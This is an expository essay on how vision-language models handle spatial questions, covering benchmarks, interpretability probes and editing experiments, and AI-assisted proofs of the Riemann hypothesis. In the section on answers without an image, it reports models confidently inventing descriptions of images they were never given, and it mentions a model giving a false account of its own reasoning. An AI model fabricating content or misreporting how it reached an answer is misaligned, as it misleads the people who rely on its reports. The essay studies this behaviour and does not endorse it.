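*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos came from collections that also include 3D scans, so the researchers could generate most questions and answers automatically.

Four kinds of question are about layout: how many cabinets a room has, which of several objects is nearest to another, in which direction an object lies for someone standing in one place and facing another, and which turns to take along a route. Three more are about measurements: the size of an object, the distance between two objects, and the size of the room. The last kind is about the order in which objects appeared. A single frame is often not enough to answer a question, because two objects may never be in view together.

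For measurements, the score depends on the relative error:

relative error = |answer − true value| / true value.

An answer's score is the share of ten limits (5%, 10% and so on up to 50%) that its error is below. If a table is 2 metres long and a model answers 2.4 metres, the error is 20%, which is below six of the limits, so the answer scores 0.6.

People answered 400 of the questions and averaged 79%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models tested, scored 33 points lower. People scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance. The gap was much narrower on measurements, because people aren't very good at estimating them either. Seven of the 12 open models did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each kind of question.

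Yang and colleagues then asked Gemini to explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window. Gemini answered that someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn right to face the window, when they would have to turn left, because it had followed the camera's movement instead of the walker's. These explanations are imperfect evidence, because a model's account of how it got an answer can be false, as with Claude's account of addition. Prompting Gemini to think step by step lowered its average score by about four points.

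### Maps drawn on a grid

Yang and colleagues tested how well Gemini could map a room by asking it to mark the centre of each object on a 10×10 grid. They compared the distance between each pair of objects with the distance on the true map, and counted the pair as correct if the two differed by no more than one grid square. Gemini got 64% of adjacent pairs right, but its accuracy fell steeply for objects farther apart. The researchers concluded that the model forms a series of local maps rather than a single map of the whole room.

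The scoring may account for part of that fall. A 20% overestimate is off by 0.4 squares for objects two squares apart, which passes, but by 1.6 squares for objects eight squares apart, which fails. So a single map of the whole room, with errors that grow in proportion to distance, could produce the same pattern as several good local maps joined badly. A better test would take pairs of objects that are equally far apart and compare pairs that appear together in a frame with pairs that don't.

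Even so, drawing a map before answering raised Gemini's accuracy on questions about which object is nearest from 46% to 56%. With the true map it reached 66%, and with the true map on a finer 20×20 grid, 78%. Inaccurate maps therefore explain some of the errors, but Gemini still got 22% of these questions wrong with the more detailed true map. The test may have used only the 50 questions of this kind that people had answered, which would fit these percentages. In that case, Gemini answered five more questions correctly with its own maps than without them.

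A drawn map is also an output, and the model's activations may contain a better or worse one.

### Scores since 2024

Models have improved a good deal on VSI-Bench. *From Indoor to Open World* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two generations of open models with 32 to 40 billion parameters. InternVL's score rose from 37.3 to 61.4 and Qwen-VL's from 37.7 to 61.5. In *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.6 when asked directly and 60.2 when it first wrote a map in text, with the camera's path and estimated coordinates for each object.

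| Kind of question | Gemini 3 Pro, asked directly | After writing out a map |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 34 | 48 |
| Nearest object | 63 | 64 |
| Direction | 51 | 62 |
| Route | 51 | 58 |
| Order of appearance | 71 | 73 |
| Size of an object | 67 | 74 |
| Distance in metres | 33 | 39 |
| Size of the room | 43 | 46 |
| Average | 53 | 60 |

The map may not account for much of the improvement. A prompt that told the model to break the problem into simpler ones, without any map, raised the average to 59.5. Both results are still well below the human average of 79, and the gap is widest on questions people find easy, such as counting.

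Progress on VSI-Bench has also carried over poorly to other places. Wu and colleagues built OpenBench, a test of 8,736 questions, from recordings they made by pushing a cart with two cameras and a laser scanner around campuses, parks and shopping malls. The newer InternVL model scored 26.9 on this test, against 22.9 for the older one, and the newer Qwen model scored 32.2 against 30.0. On distances between objects, where both tests use the same question templates, the newer InternVL models did worse than the older ones. InternVL's developers had added training questions similar to those in indoor tests, so the researchers suspect that the models learned what is typical of rooms rather than how to measure distance.

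The latest models now answer some spatial questions more accurately than people do. In *FlowBench* (2026), which includes questions about how movement changes a scene, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question about real images. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it got 85.6% right and people got 71.3%. On simulated images, people were still more accurate than every model that had no special training for the task. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

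### Answers without an image

A high score on visual questions is evidence of seeing only if the model needs the images to achieve it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions from 20 categories without showing them the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Some descriptions included details such as a car's licence plate number. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark testing, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

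They then ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

With every image removed, the models still kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

This ratio overstates how well the models answer without images, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model gets 60% of four-option questions right with images and 45% without, its mirage score is 75%. But random guessing would get 25%, so without images the model keeps only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%. The accuracy without images is a baseline like Garg's floor for probes, and only what a model scores above it can count as evidence of seeing.

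A model can score very high on an image benchmark without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions and patterns in the benchmark.

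To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that there is no image and ask it to guess. This method probably misses some of them. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when asked to guess than when it received the same questions without being told the image was missing.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but only as a proxy for whether the model relied on the image, since the output alone can't show whether it did. On OpenBench, Wu and colleagues found that seeing the video raised people's scores by 22.6 points, Gemini's by 12.4 and those of five other models by 2.2 to 6.3. On the distance questions in VSI-Bench, GPT-4o did almost as well without the video as with it.

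A small gain from video can mean that a model ignores the video or that it uses the video badly. On OpenBench's questions about direction, for example, Gemini gained only 0.9 points from the video. Even with the video, it got 28% right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't have been getting good answers from the text either.

Like Claude's false account of how it adds, the invented descriptions of missing images may imitate human explanations. When people explain something about a picture, they mention what is in it.

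### The toy bed and the cat

Even when an image is present, a model may base its answer on what is typical of that kind of object. Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a miniature bed, built at a third of normal size, and asked how big it was. Gemini identified it as a double bed and estimated 1.9 metres. The estimate didn't change when they showed it the same bed with a real cat, even though a third of 1.9 metres is about 63 centimetres, not much longer than a cat.

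The first answer was reasonable. In a single photograph, a small bed close to the camera can look just like a large one farther away, so anyone has to judge its size partly from the usual size of beds. The cat matters because its usual size is familiar too. Either the bed is unusually small or the cat is enormous, and a person would conclude that the bed is a toy.

This is one example with one model, but the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They built 20 rooms in 3D software, then changed the sizes of objects, making things like a tiny bathtub or an oversized plant, while keeping the layout and camera positions the same. The table gives scores on VSI-Bench's 0-to-100 scale for measurements.

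| | Size, normal rooms | Size, altered rooms | Distance, normal rooms | Distance, altered rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.5 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.5 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 33.0 |

In the normal rooms, the models were only about eight points worse than people at judging size. When objects had unusual sizes, the models' scores fell by nearly half, while people's scores hardly changed. Distance scores fell less, perhaps because a model can't rely on a memorized distance between a particular bathtub and a particular plant. They may still have fallen because the models use an object's assumed size to estimate distance.

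Knowing how long beds usually are is real knowledge, and text is a good source for it. The models go wrong by still relying on it when the picture shows an exception. This is close to Sutton's complaint about imitation. Most of what people write about beds concerns full-sized ones, so a model that has learned from it will usually be right about a bed's length but will misjudge the length of a toy bed.

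### Easy questions and missed details

Models also make visual mistakes with ordinary objects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four similar ones, each family based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong.

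The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions. Occasional random slips could explain much of this drop, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only about 89% of the time. Each of the five models got at least one attempt right in every family of similar questions, so they evidently can do these tasks.

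Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, which makes sense if the mistake comes before the reasoning. For example, a model that overlooks the steam above one mug will get the count wrong even if it reasons carefully.

The errors are more persistent on a harder test, presented in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which asks about things people take in at a glance. People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Elorian, a company that helped create the test, gives an example in its post *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). The question shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5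 all answered no on each of three attempts. According to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), the test's creators analysed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to missed visual clues and 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning did not help, and sometimes made the answers worse.

### Telling the causes of an error apart

One team blamed 71% of errors on spatial reasoning and another blamed 94% on vision, but they used different tests, models and error categories. Yang and colleagues counted an error as visual only if the model failed to recognise an object. If it recognised a chair but misjudged its distance, they counted that as a spatial reasoning error. A more informative approach is to change one thing about the task and see whether the error goes away.

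A model that misses an object or a detail should make mistakes even when a single picture contains everything it needs, as with the mugs. If the model missed the detail because it was small, enlarging it should help. Cropping the images in Humanity's Sixth Sense made little difference, so small details were probably not the main problem there.

A model might instead see each object but fail to combine the views. Wu and colleagues tested this with pairs of objects that never appear in the same frame. Suppose that a camera faces a lamp 3 metres away, turns 90 degrees to the right on the spot, and then faces a bin 4 metres away. To find the distance between them, a model has to place the bin in the first view, where it is 4 metres to the right. The lamp and bin are then √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres apart. In general,

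distance = |(R × p₂ + T) − p₁|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the objects' positions as seen from the camera at two different times, and R and T describe how the camera turned and moved in between. The researchers gave two models this formula and supplied some or all of the numbers.

| Information supplied | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Formula and both positions | 33.8 | 40.0 |
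| Formula and camera movement | 32.5 | 22.9 |
| Formula, positions and movement | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Positions and movement, no formula | 59.2 | 85.4 |

Both models were almost perfect when everything was supplied, so the arithmetic was not the problem. They did much worse when they had to get either the positions or the camera's movement from the video. In the last row, the models had all the measurements and only had to work out how the views fit together. Gemini usually managed this, but Qwen often didn't. Most of Gemini's difficulty was therefore in getting accurate measurements from the video.

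A model's preference for usual sizes shows in the direction of its errors. Poor perception alone would make its estimates of a tiny bathtub inaccurate without pulling them towards the length of an ordinary one. The altered rooms are good evidence of this preference because only the objects' sizes changed, although the published scores show how large the errors were, not their direction. Gemini's answer about the toy bed does show the direction. Researchers could also ask the same question without the image. If the model gives the same wrong number both times, it probably didn't get that number from the picture.

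People also sometimes stick with a familiar answer. In FlowBench, they got 84% of questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged, but 68.5% when it changed the answer. The researchers attribute people's errors mainly to a failure to update their mental picture of the scene.

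## How vision-language models represent position internally

A model that gives the wrong direction to a window may still have the correct direction in its activations. Researchers can check this in open vision-language models by reading and editing the numbers that represent a picture in the language model's input, much as they did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

### From a picture to word vectors

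A vision-language model first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. An image encoder, a separate network, turns each patch into a vector that also carries information from other patches. A small converter then changes these vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors and puts them before the question, and the language model processes them alongside the words. In Qwen2-VL, for example, each vector the language model receives covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 336 × 336 picture becomes 12 × 12 = 144 vectors.

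A vision-language model can lose information about position at several points. The encoder receives each patch's location but may not preserve it well in its output. The language model then has to connect that location with the right object and carry the result through to the answer. Tang, Zhou and Gou (2026) point out in *SpatialSV* that standard fine-tuning computes its loss only on text, so a poor vector for a patch raises the loss only if it makes the next word harder to predict.

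Tang and colleagues froze several models and trained an add-on network to estimate distances in the scene from their visual activations. Versions of a model whose activations gave better estimates also answered more spatial questions correctly. This is only a correlation, but training on 3D information also raised scores. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 55.3% on a test with several views of each scene after fine-tuning on text alone, and 62.3% when the training also included targets such as depth and 3D coordinates.

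### Moving an object by editing its name

Suppose the question is "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" To find out where the model keeps the answer, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, ran models on a photograph and on its mirror image. At one layer, they replaced some of the activations from the original with those from the mirrored version, let the model finish, and calculated

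belief shift = (score with original − score after swap) / (score with original − score with mirror image),

where the score is the one the model gives to the correct answer for the original photograph. A result of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model answered as if it had seen the mirror image.

Swapping the image patches had a strong effect in early layers, and swapping the text had more effect in later ones. Swapping only the words for the objects, such as "dog", had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. So the model seems to copy an object's position from the image onto the word for it, where the language model can reason about it.

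To isolate the position, the researchers placed images of objects in each cell of a 4×4 grid and asked whether the object was there. For each cell they calculated

spatial ID = average over objects of (the name's activation for this cell − its average over all 16 cells).

The subtraction removes the part of the activation that stays the same wherever the object is, and averaging removes the part specific to one object. The resulting vectors, which the researchers call spatial IDs, formed an approximate 4×4 grid when plotted.

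The researchers then edited the activations for the names of objects in real photographs, leaving the photographs unchanged. They added the ID for one position and subtracted the ID for its mirror image. Adding an ID from the right side of the grid made the answer "right" more likely, regardless of which answer was correct. Across 11 models, IDs chosen to reverse each answer did so for a median of 64.6% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size.

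The flips alone are only moderate evidence, because an edit that reduced a model to guessing between two answers would flip about half of them. The direction of the changes and the results for other questions are more convincing. When the other object was on the left, moving the subject's ID to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely. Moving the ID between two objects made the model more likely to say that the subject was between them. A vector that only made the word "right" more likely would not explain these answers.

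However, spatial IDs describe places in a flat picture. In LLaVA-1.5, moving an object's ID up or down also changed the model's answer about whether the object was in front of or behind something else.

The IDs also help explain the models' mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 answered incorrectly, their IDs tended to misplace the objects, so the language model was often reasoning correctly from wrong positions. By blurring parts of the pictures, Kang and colleagues tentatively traced LLaVA's errors to its image encoder and Llama's to the transfer from patches to words. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model with an extra reward for correct IDs. It reached 91% on left-right and similar questions about photographs, compared with 85% after the same number of training steps without the reward.

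### Position in the empty parts of a picture

A model also has to link each object's properties to its position, which researchers call binding. If a picture shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row, the model must keep track of which colour is on the left. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this in five models. They trained linear probes on the patches containing objects to predict whether each object came first, second or third. The probes were nearly perfect on new pictures. They also worked on empty background, where they classified the patches above and below the left-hand square as "left".

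The model uses this background information. When the researchers swapped only the patches containing the left and right squares for patches from another picture, keeping the colours the same, the answer usually stayed the same. When they swapped the whole strips around the squares, the model named the colour on the wrong side.

The researchers also removed position from the encoder's output by replacing each square's vector with that of a square of the same colour in the centre of an otherwise empty picture, and the background's vectors with those of a blank picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. Further swaps showed that the language model's middle layers had computed their own ordering. This appears to be a backup, since the model relies mainly on the encoder's information when it is available.

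These findings fit with spatial IDs if position starts out in the patches and the language model later attaches it to an object's name. Othello-GPT was not given the fact that C4 is next to B4, whereas a vision-language model's design supplies the location of every patch. Reading a location from a patch is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about space. The model does have to learn to connect the location with the right object and use it to answer a question.

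Many mistakes on photographs seem to come from a weak position signal. Cui and colleagues strengthened it by adding the probes' directions to every patch:

new patch vector = old patch vector + α × probe direction.

This edit corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while edits in random directions corrected 9.6% and 13.1%. The researchers chose the strength α separately for each picture, which makes both kinds of edit look better, but the benefit persisted when they chose α using other pictures. The Manhattan network similarly lost its place when the signal for the current intersection weakened.

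### Whose left?

An object's position in a picture determines whether it is on the viewer's left, but not whether it is on a car's left, because a car has its own left side. Linguists call each way of assigning directions a frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ball that is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to its left from a bystander's, and to its right from the car's own.

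The researchers moved a ball around objects such as cars and chairs in steps of 10 degrees and asked nine models about its position. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six models tended to answer from the camera's, as English speakers usually do, and three showed no clear tendency. When told which viewpoint to use, GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time from the camera's but averaged about 51% from the other two, where guessing would score about 50%.

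Imitation may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who describe pictures online usually take the viewer's perspective, so models get little practice with any other. Their test of GPT-4o in 109 languages is consistent with this. Hausa speakers tend to call the far side of a ball its front, while English speakers would call it the back, but GPT-4o followed the English convention even in Hausa. The researchers note that multilingual models learn largely from machine-translated captions. Their own questions were also machine-translated, which could have added to the English bias.

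These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do better at changing viewpoint when they reason in words.

### Position and heading in text models

To answer from the car's viewpoint, a model has to represent which way the car faces. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models without an image encoder track direction and position at all. The first task gave a chain of relations, such as "A is left of B, B is above C", and asked how two objects in the chain were related. The second asked which way someone faced after a series of turns. The third asked for a final position after a series of moves, rotations and other changes to coordinates. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

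The table gives results in English for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with R² for the best linear probe.

| Task | Correct answers | Best R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 49% | 0.37 | 19 |
| Heading after turns | 28% | about 0 | – |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 | 20 |

Position was partly readable in the middle layers and much less so near the output. Some of the score may come from simple cues, such as how often "left" and "right" occur in the prompt, so the interventions are important. When the researchers replaced middle-layer activations in the final-position task with activations from a different series of moves, the answers shifted towards where those moves would lead. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and small in the last layers.

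The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to look for individual spatial features. Only 12% to 18% of these features were shared across tasks, so the model doesn't seem to keep one general map. Removing the most important features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on final positions and 29% on headings. The drop on headings is poor evidence that the model tracked them, because its heading answers were already close to guessing and the probes had detected no heading information.

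An and colleagues conclude that the models have partial, task-specific representations of space. These results concern what the network computes in a single pass, since a model that can write "now facing north" after each turn has an easier task.

### What training on images adds

If text can't teach a model about space, training on pictures should help even when a test contains only words. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text models with vision-language models from the same families on 3,892 questions about scenes they had turned into detailed written descriptions. Guessing would score 27.3%, and people scored 74.4%.

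| Model | Text model | Model also trained on images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 34.81 | 35.54 | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 36.43 | 34.70 | −1.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 42.57 | 45.45 | +2.88 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 34.68 | 38.67 | +3.99 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 37.91 | 42.10 | +4.19 |
| Qwen3, 4B, with written reasoning | 42.26 | 43.70 | +1.44 |
| Qwen3, 8B, with written reasoning | 45.04 | 45.66 | +0.62 |

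Guo and colleagues interpret the image-trained models' advantage as a sign that pictures teach a language model about spatial relationships. That may be right, but in one pair the text model scored higher, and differences of less than a point could easily be chance. Writing out its reasoning raised the 8B text model's score by 7.1 points, more than image training added to any model in the table.

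Extra training is another possible cause. A later text-only release of the 4B model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 36.59, which closes almost half the gap with the image-trained version. Vision-language models also learn from enormous numbers of captions, which are much like the descriptions in the test. Vision-language models wrote some of those descriptions and questions. A fairer comparison would train two copies of a text model on the same additional captions, but show only one the pictures.

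The text models scored well above chance without ever having received visual input, which is evidence against the strong claim that such models have no spatial knowledge. The results don't settle whether the models lack grounding in Bender and Koller's sense, because the questions don't test what connects words to things.

A model can also do well on the test by reasoning in writing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.7% on questions that required a change of viewpoint, while people scored 71.2%. When it counted vehicles around a scene, its written reasoning included the possibility that a cement mixer in the middle of one view was the same one seen at the edge of the next.

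### Predicting the next view

A model can predict what each change would look like instead of describing it in words. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built WM-VLM by adding a small generating network to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. WM-VLM's intermediate "pictures" are vectors like those an image encoder produces, not images a person could view.

In the main test, the model sees a shape before and after a rotation, then must choose which of four pictures shows a new shape after the same rotation. It describes the rotation in words, generates 361 vectors for the result, and uses them to answer. In the first stage of training, the generating network learns to turn random noise into the encoder's vectors for the correct next picture. In the second, the language model learns to answer from the generated vectors. When the researchers trained both skills together from the start, accuracy stayed near chance.

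The first stage is close to what Richard Sutton asks for, because the network learns the consequences of actions, though it learns them from examples a program prepared rather than from its own attempts.

On flat shapes, WM-VLM got 87.5% right, compared with 48.25% for the original model after fine-tuning on text. On unfamiliar 3D shapes, the scores were 71.8% and 55.5%. The researchers then altered the generated vectors before the model answered.

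| Generated vectors | Flat shapes | Unfamiliar 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| In shuffled order | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Replaced with random vectors | 23.5% | 20.4% |
| Replaced with zeros | 14.0% | 14.4% |

Shuffling the vectors does little harm because each one already contains information about its place in the picture. Accuracy collapses when random vectors replace them, which shows that the model relies on what it generates. When zeros replace them, the model does worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so unfamiliar input must be disrupting it as well as depriving it of information. A more specific test would insert the vectors for a different rotation and check whether the model chose the picture that matched them.

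Models do not always rely on their intermediate visual representations. When Zha and colleagues had the model generate pixels, it scored 47.25%, and replacing the pixels with plain white made no real difference. They also cite research on other models in which corrupting the intermediate visual vectors often had little effect.

### Pictures, words and coordinates

People can reason about space without mental pictures. Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) note in *The Missing Root* that people with aphantasia, who can't form such pictures voluntarily, do as well as others on mental rotation. Magnan and Kozlowski gave a small text model a workspace that stores each object's position, rotation, size and outline as numbers. The model updates these numbers as it reads instructions. When it answers, a mask hides all the earlier text, so it has to use the workspace. After learning outlines for 2,840 nouns,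 the model could give suitable outlines to nouns left out of this training, such as "croissant". Its word vectors, learned from text, must already have contained some information about shape.

A model can therefore use a spatial world model whether or not it works with pictures. In the minimal sense, this only requires a representation that preserves the spatial structure and affects the model's answers. WM-VLM meets this standard on the rotation tasks. It also predicts the result of an action before answering, which is a simple form of what planning requires.

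A model that reasons in words can also count as using a spatial world model if it writes down positions, updates them and answers from them. Models score better with written reasoning, which shows that writing helps but not that the stated positions determine the answer. A model's written account can also misdescribe how it reached an answer, as Claude's account of its addition did. Researchers could test whether the stated positions matter by changing "left" to "right" partway through the written reasoning and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match. The present evidence for a spatial world model is stronger for WM-VLM than for models that reason in words, though only for rotating shapes.

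## Success on problems whose answers no text contained

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answers, and a model's training text may often have contained something close to them. That is much less likely for problems that nobody had solved. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics between September and November 2026. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), mocks critics who call language models stochastic parrots. In the same month, an OpenAI model got a perfect score on a set of games that come without instructions.

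### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

where s can be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so that they lie on a single line.

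The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes up to one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error for primes up to x is less than

√x × log x / (8π)

whenever x is at least 2,657. For one million this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. Before the proof, nobody could rule out much larger errors further along the number line.

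AI had already made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which, as Aaronson describes it, puts every zero within 3/8 of the line. That limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) for the full hypothesis. For x = 10^24, the two limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, ignoring smaller factors.

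### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the problem. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, and a zero counts m times if the polynomial's first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. So if every point is a zero of multiplicity m,

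number of points ≤ D / m.

A polynomial of degree 12, for example, can have at most four triple zeros. The argument needs high multiplicity to give a good limit, and multiplicity depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) excerpts a statement by Alpöge. He writes that he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, then found the corresponding situation for whole numbers, where a chain of "theta lifts" could stand in for multiplicity. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. By his account, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge counts this among tens of contributions that left him in awe, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

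This division of labour is uncertain because it rests on one person's account. Alpöge is not an expert in the parts that Claude worked out and described them from a machine-written summary, which "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Still, the human contribution was probably large, because the proof seems to have needed its author's expertise, unlike other recent AI results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

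Some of those other results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little expert help. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got a proof of a conjecture from ChatGPT. The proof used a method that no human had thought of, so Price almost certainly didn't supply it.

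### How a computer checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed logical rules. A language model can write a convincing proof with a gap, but the kernel would reject it. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

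Lean does not check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the one people care about. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Several kernels then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

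Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no step was left as an assumption. The theorems include a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers, among other things, how evenly primes are spread over the possible last digits.

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines and to produce a more readable version of 300,000 lines. The theorems are identical, and six kernels accepted the shorter version. Alpöge had bet that most of the argument was unnecessary, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

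The rewrite matters because Freeborn's account ties understanding to compactness. More than 99% of the first version's seventeen million lines turned out to be dispensable, so its length, which made it look more like brute-force search than insight, was a poor measure of how complicated the underlying idea was. The rewrite doesn't show that Claude had the compact argument in its activations when it wrote the long one.

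### Having a proof and understanding why it holds

The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted the theorem.

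Thurston also listed ways to think about a derivative, such as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, and the result of a rule that turns x³ into 3x². A student who knows only the rule will get many answers right, but someone who can switch between these views will see connections that aren't apparent from the rule. This is close to Beckmann and Queloz's idea that understanding means grasping connections.

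By this standard, the quasi-Riemann proof explained something. Experts have worked through it, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it contains no new concepts but reveals hidden connections between old ones. It relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of these ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

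Opinions of the full Riemann proof were much harsher. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several from the press. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville called what Alpöge released "garbled", and Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was more hopeful and said that the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

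Four days after the release, the journalist Williams wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained new ideas. Human-readable versions are in progress. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 22 November version derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality is reduced to thirteen further hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

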